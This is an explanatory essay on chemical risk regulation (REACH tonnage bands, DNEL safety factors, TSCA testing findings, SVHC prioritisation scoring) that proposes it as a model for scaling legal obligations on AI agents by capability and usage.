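# Hazard, exposure and AI agents: whether chemical regulation offers a model for scaling obligations

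## Hazard, exposure and risk in toxicology

Toxicologists, who study how substances harm living things, distinguish between hazard and exposure. A substance's hazard is its capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people or the environment, how often and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm, and it depends on both. Chemical law relies heavily on this distinction. Under the European Union's main chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company must supply more safety data as the tonnage of a substance it makes or imports each year increases. Tonnage is used as a proxy for exposure.

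Formaldehyde is a colourless, strong-smelling gas that comes from pressed-wood furniture, car exhaust, burning candles and people's own bodies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a formal evaluation of it in 2019. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* lists eye and airway inflammation after a short exposure, such as fifteen minutes, and reduced lung function, asthma and cancer after long periods of breathing it in. The inflammation passes once the exposure stops. These effects are the hazard, which is the same in a furniture factory and a living room, but the risk depends on how much formaldehyde people are exposed to. EPA found the greatest risk among people who work with formaldehyde, particularly without protective equipment, and a high risk among frequent users of products such as craft supplies and leather goods, especially new ones. It found no environmental risk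 that counted towards its verdict, since concentrations in the air are far below those that do ecological damage.

Dose is the amount of a substance that a person or animal takes in. Toxicologists usually express it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day). For someone sitting in a newly furnished room, exposure is the concentration of a chemical in the air over the hours they spend there, and dose is the amount they inhale.

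The idea that harm depends on dose goes back to Paracelsus, a Swiss physician and alchemist, who included it in a defence of his work written in 1538 and printed in 1564, after his death. Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word . . . “Nothing is not a poison”*, gives the key line in English as "Only the dose determines that a thing is not a poison", which is usually shortened to "the dose makes the poison". Hedesan (2018), in *Alchemy, potency, imagination*, thinks Paracelsus meant to shock his readers, but also finds in the passage the core of a theory of poison that he had set out at least ten years earlier. Paracelsus's wording goes slightly further than the slogan, because it implies that everything is harmless at some low enough dose. Toxicologists dispute this for some causes of cancer.

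### The four steps of risk assessment

Regulators apply the principle through a standard procedure, which comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book. A committee wrote it at the direction of the US Congress after disputes over saccharin, nitrites, asbestos and formaldehyde in home insulation. In a history of its work on risk, EPA describes the book as groundbreaking and says its principles are still part of the agency's practice.

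The committee split risk assessment into four steps. In the first, hazard identification, assessors determine whether a substance can cause a particular illness. In theory the answer is yes or no, but human data are seldom good enough to settle the question, so assessors often ask whether the substance causes the illness in test animals. An agency may stop after this step, either because it finds no harm or because policy or statute lets it act on the hazard alone.

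The next step, dose-response assessment, estimates how the frequency of the illness changes with the dose. Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice. In the cancer studies that the committee described, one group of animals got the highest dose it could tolerate, another got half that dose, and a control group got none. This design is good for detecting carcinogens but poorly suited to estimating how cancer frequency changes with dose.

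In exposure assessment, assessors measure or estimate how intensely, how often and for how long people encounter the substance, by what route, and how many people do. The committee remarked that these data are typically incomplete, and that assessors often apply measurements from one small group of workers to a much larger group. In the last step, risk characterisation, they combine the exposure estimate with the dose-response curve to estimate the expected harm, along with the uncertainties from every earlier step.

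Deciding what to do about a risk involves costs, politics and values, and the committee put it under a separate heading, risk management. But the committee also counted some of the choices made within risk assessment as policy, because the data are incomplete at every step and someone has to choose how to fill the gaps.

### From a rat study to a safe level

For many kinds of harm, toxicologists assume there is a threshold dose below which the body copes without harm. They then look for a dose safely within the flat part of the graph of harm against dose, before harm starts to rise. Under REACH, the result is the derived no-effect level (DNEL), which people's exposure should not exceed.

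Suppose that rats took a substance every day for 90 days, and that 100 mg/kg/day was the highest dose at which the experimenters saw no harm. An assessor divides that figure by a series of safety factors, which allow for the ways in which laboratory rats differ from people at large. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which helps to run REACH, prefers factors that rest on data about the substance itself. For cases without such data, ECHA's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment, Chapter R.8* (2010) has these defaults:

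| Reason for the factor | Default |
|---|---|
| Rats have a faster metabolism for their size than people | 4 |
| Other differences between rats and people | 2.5 |
| Differences among people in the general population | 10 |
| A 90-day study has to stand in for long-term exposure | 2 |

The factors multiply to 4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2 = 200, so the DNEL is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 mg/kg/day. The factor of 4 is the ratio of human to rat body weight raised to the power of 0.25. A 70 kg person weighs 280 times as much as a 250 g rat, and 280^0.25 is about 4. The factor of 10 is more of a convention. ECHA acknowledges that protecting the most sensitive person would require an unworkably large factor, so it uses one that should protect the larger part of the population.

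With a DNEL in hand, the assessor can calculate the risk characterisation ratio, which ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment, Part E* (2016) gives as

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ DNEL.

Someone who takes in 0.1 mg/kg/day has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and someone who takes in 0.75 mg/kg/day has a ratio of 1.5. ECHA treats a ratio below 1 as adequate control of the risk. If the ratio is above 1, the company has to refine its data or tighten its precautions and recalculate, until the ratio falls below 1 or it becomes clear that the company cannot show control. The ratio has to be below 1 for every exposed population, route into the body and duration of exposure.

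The result depends on the factors used. For workers, ECHA uses a factor of 5 instead of 10, since a workforce does not include the very young, the very old or the very ill. The DNEL then doubles to 1 mg/kg/day, so an exposure of 0.75 passes. If the company had run only a 28-day study, the factor for duration would be 6 instead of 2, and the DNEL for the general public would drop to about 0.17. Because shorter studies lead to stricter limits, companies have some reason to test for longer.

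### Harms with no known safe dose

Some substances cause cancer by damaging DNA directly, and toxicologists usually assume that these have no threshold below which they are harmless. The standard dose-response curve is a straight line through zero, so halving the dose halves the chance that the substance causes a tumour, and any dose above zero carries some risk.

No DNEL can be set in that case. ECHA instead uses a "derived minimal effect level", a dose at which the remaining risk is very low, and someone has to decide how low that risk should be. ECHA suggests a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in a million for the general public, but notes that no EU law sets a tolerable risk level.

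The exposure limit depends heavily on which dose-response curve the assessor picks. Suppose a two-year rat study finds no extra tumours at 10 mg/kg/day and extra tumours in a quarter of the animals at 100. If the assessor assumes a threshold, they start from 10 and divide by 4 × 2.5 × 10 (a study that long needs no factor for duration), which gives a limit of 0.1 mg/kg/day. If they assume a straight line, they follow ECHA's method, starting from 100 and applying only the factor of 4, which gives 25. They then divide by a further 250,000 to bring the risk down from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. This gives a limit of 0.0001 mg/kg/day, a thousand times lower than the threshold limit.

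Experiments can't realistically settle which reading is right. The largest animal study when the National Research Council committee wrote used 24,000 animals, and its designers set out only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. But regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The study seemed to show a threshold for bladder cancer until analysts replotted the data at a finer scale and found that tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses. Several dose-response curves tend to fit the same results about equally well, but ECHA says their predictions can differ by orders of magnitude below the doses tested. Even if every person has a threshold, those thresholds differ, so the population as a whole need not have a single one.

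A default therefore usually decides the matter, and defaults can be disputed, as with formaldehyde. In December 2025, EPA (2025) proposed to base its estimates of the risk from inhaling the gas on eye and airway irritation, arguing that controlling irritation would also protect against cancer. This reasoning assumes a threshold, and EPA cited the support of its scientific advisers. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) objected that formaldehyde damages DNA directly, that cancer depends on how long people breathe the gas as well as on its concentration, and that EPA's own 2005 guidelines make straight-line extrapolation the default when nobody has established how a substance causes a cancer. It also objected to EPA's reduction of the safety factor for differences among people from 3 to 1. With the lower factor, EPA arrived at 0.3 parts per million, although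 one study had found more nose and throat irritation above roughly 0.065 parts per million.

OEHHA seems to have the stronger argument about duration, because short studies of irritation cannot show the effects of breathing the chemical for decades. EPA's case depends on the claim that the cancers appear only with sustained exposure at levels well above those that cause irritation, and its advisers were divided on the biology.

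A similar dispute is under way over radiation. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that US nuclear operators must keep doses under fixed limits and also reduce them to a level "as low as reasonably achievable". The second duty rests on the straight-line model, in which every bit of dose carries some risk, so there is always a reason to reduce it further. At low doses it is much harder to tell whether the radiation or something else caused a cancer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed to drop the second duty, and in late August 2026 Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported that it was preparing to go ahead. The choice of curve can therefore affect both where a limit lies and whether an operator who has met it must reduce doses further.

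### What the "times" sign means

A common summary is "risk = hazard × exposure". The formula correctly shows that there is no risk without both a hazard and exposure, but it is misleading as arithmetic. ECHA's assessors compare an exposure with a safe level, in the same units, to see which is larger. If they multiplied scores out of 5 instead, a potent carcinogen used in a few workshops (4 for hazard × 2 for exposure) would rate the same as a mild irritant found in every kitchen (2 × 4), and neither score would show whether the substance was safe.

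The ratio also does not measure how much harm to expect. A ratio of 1.5 does not mean that 50% more people will fall ill. The person in the example who takes in 0.75 mg/kg/day has a smaller safety margin than the rules require, but that intake is still 133 times lower than the dose that left the rats unharmed.

Multiplying hazard by exposure is strictly correct only when the dose-response relationship is a straight line with no threshold. The expected number of cancers is then the slope of the line times the average dose times the number of people, so twice as many people at the same dose means twice as many expected cancers. If there is a threshold and a million people each stay under a sound DNEL, a second million under it should add no harm, but a few people well above it may be harmed.

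Sometimes assessors can derive neither a no-effect level nor a minimal-effect level, because the data show that a substance does harm but not at what dose. Instead of calculating a ratio, ECHA then classes the hazard as high, moderate or low and asks for stricter precautions for higher hazards. The whole assessment covers only normal use, not faults or accidents. A separate EU law on major accidents covers sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances.

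Some writers on AI have borrowed the equation, replacing hazard with what a system can do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For example, a company might ask an agent to repair a fault in its software, and the agent would read the code, change it, run the tests and release the new version. Developers can test what an agent can do and measure how much people use it. The question is whether legal duties on those who build and run agents could scale with these two measurements, as duties on chemical companies scale with hazard and exposure, and where the comparison fails.

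## How REACH ties testing duties to tonnage

Under REACH, higher tonnage mainly increases a company's duty to find out what its substance does and report it. The EU adopted the regulation in 2006, when companies were selling tens of thousands of chemicals with little or no safety data. Earlier law had required companies to test substances introduced after September 1981, but let them keep selling the roughly 100,000 older ones, which made up almost all of the tonnage. If an older substance looked suspicious, public authorities had to investigate it and show that it posed a risk, and they completed very few of these investigations.

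Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the legal text of REACH, is headed "No data, no market". It bars companies from making a substance in the EU or selling it there until they have registered it. The duty starts at one tonne a year, although polymers and substances used in food and medicines are exempt. To register, a company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on what the substance is, how people use it, what the tests found and how to handle it safely. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and issues a registration number, but the number does not mean ECHA has judged the substance safe. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) explains that REACH makes industry responsible for safe use, while regulators concentrate on spot checks and especially problematic areas.

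Companies could not register every older substance at once, so the EU staggered the deadlines, mostly by tonnage. Companies had to register substances at 1,000 tonnes or more a year by November 2010, those at 100 to 1,000 tonnes by May 2013, and those at 1 to 100 tonnes by May 2018. The 2010 deadline also covered two groups of severely hazardous substances at lower tonnages. It applied from one tonne a year to substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and from 100 tonnes to those very toxic to water life.

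### The four tonnage bands

A tonnage band is a range for how much of a substance one registrant, the company registering it, makes or imports in a year. Article 12 sets thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Each threshold adds another annex of required information, so a company at 1,000 tonnes must comply with all four. The bands are still in force, since the European Commission suspended a wider reform of REACH in April 2026, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

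| Tonnes a year | Annex added | Main tests added | What they detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Melting point, solubility, flammability; skin and eye tests; mutation test in bacteria; single oral dose in rats; tests on water fleas and algae; biodegradability | Fire and explosion; burns, irritation and allergy; damage to genes; poisoning from one dose; harm to water life; whether the substance breaks down |
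| 10 to 100 | VIII | Mutation tests in mammalian cells; 28-day dosing study; screening study for reproduction; short-term fish test | Further damage to genes; organ damage from repeated doses; early signs of harm to fertility or offspring; poisoning of fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day dosing study; study of development before birth; long-term tests on fish and water fleas; build-up in fish | Damage that develops slowly; malformations; lasting harm to water life; accumulation in living things |
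| 1,000 or more | X | Study of development in a second species; extended one-generation reproduction study; long-term tests on soil and sediment life | Malformations that the first species did not show; harm to fertility and to offspring as they grow up; lasting harm on land and in sediment |

Most of the Annex VII tests are quick and need no live mammals. The bacterial test, for instance, uses a strain that cannot grow without a particular nutrient. A technician puts the bacteria on a dish with hardly any of that nutrient, adds the substance and counts the colonies. Only mutated bacteria can multiply there, so if the dish has many more colonies than an untreated one, the substance probably damages genes. Older substances in this band need only physical and chemical data unless there are signs of hazard.

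Annex VIII adds studies in which animals receive the substance daily. In the screening study for reproduction, rats get it before mating, through pregnancy and for a short time after the birth. The groups are small, so the study can detect a strong effect on fertility or on the young but can easily miss a weak one. reachonline.eu's *Toxicological Information*, an online copy of the relevant part of the annex, lists cases in which the company can skip this study. For example, it can do so if it already knows that the substance causes cancer by damaging genes and has suitable precautions in place, since more data would then add little to them.

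The 90-day study in Annex IX is the kind that supplied the starting dose for the DNEL calculation in the previous section. *OECD 408/OCSPP 870.3100*, a description of the study by the testing company Labcorp, explains that the laboratory gives each group of rats a different fixed dose every day, by tube or in food or water. In the prenatal development study, the laboratory gives the substance to pregnant animals and examines the foetuses for malformations.

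At 1,000 tonnes, Annex X adds the extended one-generation study, in which the parents receive the substance before mating and the offspring keep receiving it as they grow up, so the study can show harm that appears only at sexual maturity. Even in this band, ECHA can require a two-year cancer study only if people's exposure is widespread or prolonged and earlier results point towards cancer.

The annexes list the information a company must provide, and new animal tests are supposed to be a last resort. The company must first look at existing studies, tests on cells, computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure, and data on similar substances, and it can use these instead of a new animal test if it can justify doing so. From Annex VIII upwards, it can also omit some animal studies by showing that exposure is absent or well controlled. Tonnage therefore sets the default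 amount of testing, which better information about exposure can reduce.

### The chemical safety report

From 10 tonnes a year, a company must also carry out a chemical safety assessment and document it in a chemical safety report. Under Article 14, the company assesses the substance's hazards to human health and the environment, along with physical hazards such as explosion. It also checks whether the substance persists in the environment and builds up in living things. If the substance is not hazardous under the regulation's criteria, the assessment can stop there.

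If the substance is hazardous, the company has to estimate exposure for every use it has identified. It describes each use in an exposure scenario, a set of working conditions and precautions. For a cleaning solvent, one scenario could cover workers dipping metal parts into an open tank for four hours a day under an extractor fan, and another could cover people wiping down a bicycle at home. The company calculates a risk characterisation ratio for each scenario. For water, soil and air, it uses a "predicted no-effect concentration" in place of the DNEL.

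The company must then apply the precautions at its own sites and recommend them to customers in the safety data sheet it supplies with the substance. The report need not cover risks to human health from cosmetics or food packaging, which have their own laws.

REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure when deciding how much testing to require. Below 10 tonnes, a company gives only a basic description of exposure, such as who uses the substance and how it might enter the body. Above 10 tonnes, a company with a hazardous substance has to estimate exposure directly, so for these companies it matters less if tonnage is a poor guide.

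### Why the larger studies need approval

A company must have the Annex VII and VIII data when it registers. If an Annex IX or X study is missing, the company should not run it yet, but should submit a testing proposal in its dossier and wait for ECHA's decision. These studies are expensive and use many animals. An extended one-generation study can use well over a thousand rats, counting the pups.

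In the preamble to the European Union regulation, the legislators said they wanted testing to match real information needs and to avoid unnecessary animal tests. Before ECHA decides on a test, anyone who already has relevant data gets 45 days to submit it. ECHA's draft decision then goes to a committee of the member states, and if the committee cannot agree unanimously, the Commission decides.

Companies that register the same substance must also share results from tests on vertebrate animals, and they split the cost. One company, the lead registrant, normally submits the hazard data for the group. Each company needs only the data for its own band, so a small importer does not have to help pay for an Annex X study that only a competitor making 5,000 tonnes needs. Later registrants can use a study for free 12 years after its submission.

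In the top two tonnage bands, a company can sell a substance before completing all the required tests, so "no data, no market" is not quite accurate there. ECHA can treat a dossier as complete when it contains a proposal for a 90-day study instead of the results. The EU accepted that slow or reproductive harm might be discovered later, when people may already have been exposed, to reduce unnecessary animal testing and duplicated work.

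### One substance from 0.9 to 1,500 tonnes

Suppose a company invents a solvent for cleaning metal parts. It is the solvent's only maker, is too large for small-firm discounts, and has no earlier animal studies to draw on. Consumers who use the solvent at home take in 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight per day.

At 0.9 tonnes a year, the company does not have to register the solvent or pay ECHA anything. It is still responsible for making sure the solvent does no harm, and other laws on labelling and worker protection still apply.

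A company that makes 5 tonnes of a solvent a year has to register it before production reaches one tonne. It first asks the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether anyone else has registered the solvent, then submits its registration with the Annex VII data, a basic description of exposure and guidance on safe use. Nobody has yet given the solvent to an animal for more than a day, so the company has no derived no-effect level (DNEL) for long-term exposure.

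At 60 tonnes, the company must submit the Annex VIII data and a chemical safety report. It had to tell ECHA what extra information it would need as soon as production reached 10 tonnes. Suppose the 28-day study finds no harm at 100 mg/kg/day. With ECHA's default factors for a study of that length, the DNEL for the general public is 100 ÷ (4 × 2.5 × 10 × 6), or about 0.17 mg/kg/day. Consumer exposure is 0.1 mg/kg/day, so the risk characterisation ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.6, which counts as adequate control.

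At **400 tonnes**, the company has to propose the Annex IX studies to ECHA for approval, including the 90-day study and the prenatal development study. Suppose the 90-day study finds liver damage at 100 mg/kg/day, and the highest dose without harm is now 15. The factor for duration falls from 6 to 2 because the study is longer, but the DNEL still drops to 15 ÷ 200 = 0.075 mg/kg/day. The ratio of consumer exposure to the DNEL rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.075, or about 1.3. The company now has to refine its estimates or change how people use the solvent, for example by selling it to consumers in a weaker mixture.

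At 1,500 tonnes, the company has to propose the Annex X studies, including the extended one-generation study and a developmental study in a second species. If these studies show harm at lower doses, the company recalculates its safe levels and may have to tighten its precautions again.

The duties increase in steps. Growth from 60 to 99 tonnes would have added no new annex, but reaching 100 adds all of Annex IX. Because the company proposed the 90-day study only after passing 100 tonnes, it sold the solvent at a larger scale for some time before it learned about the liver damage. Each consumer took in the same amount at 60 tonnes as at 400, but at 400 more people were exposed and the company knew more about the solvent.

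ECHA's fees also rise with the band. These are the standard rates in the November 2025 text of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008):

| Tonnes a year | Registering alone | Registering jointly | Moving up from the band below, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | €2,078 | €1,558 | n/a |
| 10 to 100 | €5,585 | €4,190 | €3,507 |
| 100 to 1,000 | €14,939 | €11,204 | €9,353 |
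| 1,000 or more | €40,270 | €30,202 | €25,332 |

In the lowest band, a company that supplies all the Annex VII data pays no fee, which gives companies with older substances a reason to supply more than the minimum. The solvent company pays €3,507 + €9,353 + €25,332 = €38,192. The smallest firms pay far less, at most €1,685 to register on their own.

Each tenfold rise in the threshold multiplies the standard fee by only about 2.7, so the fee per tonne falls from about €560 at exactly 10 tonnes to about €40 at exactly 1,000 tonnes. The company pays laboratories separately for the studies, which cost much more than the fees in the upper bands.

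### Why the legislators chose tonnage

The legislators wrote in the preamble that requirements should rise with volume because volume gives "an indication of the potential for exposure" of people and the environment. If a company makes more of a substance, other things being equal, more workers handle it, more products contain it and more of it ends up in rivers. But the legislators did not treat volume as an exact measure of exposure. A factory that makes a substance only to turn it into another one, under strictly controlled conditions, has to submit much less information whatever the tonnage, and pays only the fee for the lowest tonnage band.

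Lawmakers also considered cost. The preamble limits the duty to companies above a certain volume "to enable them to carry the associated burden". A company that sells 1,000 tonnes of a substance can usually afford a reproduction study, but one that sells two tonnes often cannot. The one-tonne threshold also exempts most laboratory research, since scientists seldom need that much of a substance. A company can get a five-year exemption for larger-scale product development.

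REACH uses tonnage as a rough measure of both exposure and ability to pay, but the two don't always match. A very expensive substance sold in small quantities might bring in enough money to pay for thorough testing, but its tonnage would be too low to require it.

Tonnage is also easy to count. A company knows from its production and import records how much it handles, and an inspector can check the figure against invoices and customs papers. Exposure is much harder to establish, because it depends on what thousands of customers do with the substance.

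Another reason not to scale the first round of testing by hazard is that the tests are meant to discover the hazard. If only substances known to be dangerous needed testing, companies would have an incentive not to look for danger. Before 2006, the law worked much like this for older chemicals. Tonnage avoids the problem because a company knows its tonnage before it runs any tests.

The bands do not restrict how much of a substance a company can sell or what people can use it for. A company with a complete registration can sell 1,500 tonnes as freely as 5. A higher band can lead to tighter precautions, as with the solvent, but only if the company finds a problem in the new data or estimates that exposure is too high. The EU limits uses, or requires permission for any use, under other parts of REACH, where it looks at the hazard and the use directly.

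## Rules that combine hazard with exposure, and rules that use hazard alone

The tonnage bands apply regardless of how a substance affects people, but other rules in chemical law depend on how dangerous it is and how people use it. Some duties apply only if there is both a hazard and exposure. Other duties begin at a lower tonnage if the substance is more hazardous. In some schemes, officials score hazard and exposure and add the points together. In the United States, regulators can require testing based on either hazard or exposure. Some rules depend on hazard alone, however little of the substance anyone makes. A scheme for AI agents would have to choose among the same options.

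### Duties that need both

Under REACH, a company making 1 to 10 tonnes a year of an older substance must supply basic physical and chemical data. Annex III, *Criteria for Substances Registered in Quantities Between 1 and 10 Tonnes* (2006), gives two grounds for also requiring health and environmental data. The first, which applies regardless of use, is a prediction that the substance is likely to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or to persist in the environment and build up in living things. The second is a prediction of any health or environmental hazard, such as skin irritation, together with "dispersive or diffuse" use, particularly in consumer products. New substances always need the full data, according to *Registration*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority.

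ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) gives some invented examples. In one, a substance in a hobby glue shows no sign of hazard, so its maker can skip the health and environmental tests even though consumers use it. In another, a substance in a consumer article resembles a harmful one, so its maker has to supply all the required information. ECHA interprets dispersive use broadly to include use by consumers and by tradespeople outside factories. It also includes use in factories, unless there are only a few sites and they keep the substance rigorously contained.

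Annex III relies on predictions because few test results exist at this tonnage. ECHA has published an inventory of substances that show signs of hazard, to help companies decide whether they qualify for the reduced data. Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, notes that the inventory doesn't cover how a substance is used, which depends on each company's supply chain. A company whose substance is listed may therefore still qualify. A company can also use its own evidence to rebut the inventory. In one of ECHA's cases, a suspected carcinogen turns out not to be one, and its maker doesn't have to do the extra tests.

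The weakness is that an unstudied substance can look the same as a harmless one. ECHA describes a company that makes a pigment for a consumer article and has no health data on it except one reassuring skin test. Similar substances and computer models give no cause for concern, so the company needs no further tests. That is reasonable if the models predict the toxicity of such pigments well, but otherwise the company benefits from its lack of data.

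At 10 tonnes a year or more, a company carrying out a chemical safety assessment considers hazard first. It estimates exposure only if the chemical falls into one of the hazard classes listed in REACH Online's *Article 14*, a copy of the legal text. The list covers most hazard classes, but not drowsiness. A company could therefore sell 5,000 tonnes a year of a solvent whose only known effect is drowsiness without having to estimate how much of it people breathe in.

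Assessing hazard first saves a lot of work, but it makes the whole assessment depend on the hazard tests. A company registering a substance at 60 tonnes has normally run only a small screening study for reproductive harm, which can miss weak effects. If the study misses damage to unborn children and the substance has no other listed hazard, the company will not estimate exposure, however many pregnant women use the product.

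### A lower tonnage for a worse hazard

When the EU staggered the registration deadlines for older substances, it set lower tonnage thresholds for the more hazardous ones. The table applies Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* to a company selling 5 tonnes a year and one selling 200.

| Older substance | Tonnage that brought the 2010 deadline | Deadline at 5 tonnes | Deadline at 200 tonnes |
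|---|---|---|---|
| Causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | 1 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Very toxic to water life, with lasting effects | 100 | 2018 | 2010 |
| Any other | 1,000 | 2018 | 2013 |

A company selling 5 tonnes of a known carcinogen had to register it seven and a half years before a company selling 5 tonnes of an ordinary substance. One tonne of the carcinogen had the same deadline as 1,000 tonnes of the ordinary substance. Legislators took that ratio from the thresholds of the tonnage bands, not from a dose-response curve. The thresholds are easy to administer but don't measure how much more dangerous a carcinogen is.

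The early deadline applied only to substances that already had an official hazard classification under an older directive. Companies could wait until 2013 or 2018 to register an untested carcinogen, just as they could for a harmless substance. Hazard also affected only the registration date, so a company making 5 tonnes of a carcinogen did not have to run the 90-day study required at 100 tonnes. All three deadlines have passed, so Article 23 no longer has much practical effect. But it shows that a legislature can make a volume threshold depend on hazard without calculating a risk for each substance.

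### Either factor in US law

The main US chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), makes EPA justify the tests it requires and has no tonnage bands. Under section 4, reproduced in govinfo's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures*, EPA can do so by finding that a substance "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. It can also do so by finding that companies make the substance in substantial quantities and that a lot of it reaches people or the environment. Either way, EPA must also find that existing data are inadequate and that testing is necessary.

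In 1990 a federal appeals court sent back EPA's testing rule for cumene, an industrial chemical, because the agency had not explained what criteria it used for an exposure finding. EPA published its criteria in 1993. As EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* sets them out, companies must make or import at least 1 million pounds of the substance, about 454 tonnes. In addition, one of the following must hold:

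- companies release 1 million pounds of it, or 10% of what they make or import
- it reaches 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general population
- EPA judges human exposure to be significant in the particular case.

One worker therefore counts the same as 10 consumers or 100 members of the public, presumably because workers tend to handle larger amounts for longer.

Suppose companies make 2 million pounds of a solvent that 1,200 workers use, and nobody has studied its effects. EPA can make an exposure finding. If companies make only 100,000 pounds of a different solvent, but it damages nerves in rats, EPA can make a hazard finding. Suppose a third solvent reaches 50,000 consumers, but companies make only 900,000 pounds of it. EPA can make neither finding under these criteria, because production is too low for an exposure finding and there is no evidence of harm to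 support a hazard finding.

EPA needs some evidence of exposure to make a hazard finding, although it needs no evidence of harm to make an exposure finding. It can infer exposure, and a single brief exposure may be enough, but a theoretical possibility of exposure is not. EPA's reading follows a 1988 court decision on 2-ethylhexanoic acid, another industrial chemical.

EPA can also place controls on a new chemical while it waits for data, and its *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* again lists risk and exposure as separate grounds for doing so. The current text of section 5, also on govinfo, requires EPA to act if it finds both substantial production and either substantial release or significant human exposure.

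Exposure findings address Annex III's weakness because a company cannot avoid testing a widely used chemical by knowing nothing about it. But a section 4 test rule also requires public notice and a comment period, and companies can challenge EPA in court, as they did over cumene. Under REACH, a company that passes 100 tonnes must propose the next set of tests even if no regulator has made a finding.

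### Substances of very high concern

The EU uses hazard alone to identify a "substance of very high concern". REACH Online's *Article 57* gives the criteria, none of which mentions tonnage or use. They cover the most firmly established causes of cancer, mutations and reproductive harm. They also cover substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), which last in the environment, build up in living things and poison them. Substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) qualify even if they are not toxic. The EU can add other substances case by case if there is evidence of probable serious effects that cause an equivalent level of concern.

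Officials put these substances on the Candidate List. In February 2026 they added n-hexane, a solvent in coatings and cleaning agents, because repeated exposure damages particular organs. EMSNow's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026) gives the total as 253 entries, some covering groups of chemicals. The European Commission can then move a substance to the Authorisation List, after which companies need permission to keep using it.

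Volume and use come in when ECHA decides which substances to recommend for that move. Article 58(3) of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* says that priority should normally go to substances with "PBT or vPvB properties", "wide dispersive use" or "high volumes", but does not say how to weigh one against another. ECHA's *Prioritisation of substances of very high concern (SVHCs)* (2014) gives each factor up to 15 points and adds them up:

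| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Properties | 1 for cancer, mutations or reproductive harm; 7 for hormone disruption; 13 for PBT or vPvB; 15 for PBT or vPvB plus another listed property |
| Volume | 3 below 10 tonnes a year, then 3 more at each tenfold step, up to 15 from 10,000 tonnes |
| Use | 5 at industrial sites; 10 by professionals such as painters; 15 by consumers |

Melamine, which manufacturers use in resins, foams and coatings, scored 40 out of 45 in results ECHA published in February 2024. It got 13 points for its properties, the score ECHA gives to PBT substances and those that raise similar concerns. Industry estimated that 95% of the tonnage went to uses that need no authorisation, mainly turning melamine into other substances. ECHA counted only the remainder, which it put above 10,000 tonnes a year, enough for the full 15 points for volume. Professional use added 10 points,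 and ECHA added 2 more because melamine could escape from the plastic, textile and wooden articles that contain it. ECHA later recommended melamine for authorisation, as TeknoScienze's *Four substances recommended for REACH authorisation* reports.

Under this points system, a PBT substance at under 10 tonnes a year (13 points for hazard + 3 for volume) ties with a carcinogen at over 10,000 tonnes (1 + 15) if both have the same kind of use. A carcinogen gets only one hazard point because Article 58(3) singles out persistent substances, and everything on the Candidate List is already severely hazardous. ECHA acknowledges that the weights rest on expert judgement and agreement, and that science cannot settle them.

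Adding the scores also gives a different result from multiplying them. ECHA gave 42 points to medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use in PVC and metalworking fluids. It then noted that a planned restriction would end every use that needs authorisation. With those uses gone, volume and use would both score zero, but the total would drop only to 15, because the score for the substance's properties would not change. Multiplying the three scores would give zero. The difference would matter if a duty started at a fixed score, but it hardly matters for a queue, because a substance with 15 points is near the back anyway.

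ECHA uses the total only to decide the order in which to take substances, and says that the total does not measure risk. Companies assess the risks of particular uses later, when they apply for permission. ECHA limits the number of substances in each round to what officials and applicants can handle. In the round opened in February 2026, ECHA (2026) proposed four substances, including two vPvB additives for plastics at 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year.

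When data on a substance are missing or contradictory, ECHA makes realistic worst-case assumptions. It did this for bisphenol S, which is used to make thermal paper for till receipts, because the registrations did not show how the tonnage was split between uses. This gives companies a reason to supply better data, whereas under Annex III a lack of data can save them money.

### Why persistence defeats a yearly limit

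A yearly limit restricts how much of a substance enters the environment each year, but people are exposed to whatever has built up there. These two amounts are closely related only when the substance breaks down quickly.

Suppose a company makes 10 tonnes a year and all of it ends up in the environment. If the substance has a half-life of 10 days, so that half of it breaks down in that time, the amount in the environment soon levels off at about 0.4 tonnes. With a half-life of 100 years, there are 10 tonnes after one year and about 271 after 30. The general formula is

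eventual stock = yearly release × half-life ÷ 0.69,

with the half-life in years. For the long-lived substance this gives about 1,440 tonnes, which the environment would approach only after several centuries. If the company stopped after 30 years, the short-lived substance would be almost gone within a few months, but about 220 tonnes of the other would still be there 30 years later.

A limit of 1 tonne a year would cut all these figures to a tenth, but the long-lived stock would still grow for centuries. To cap the stock at a chosen level within a few decades, regulators would have to limit the total amount ever released.

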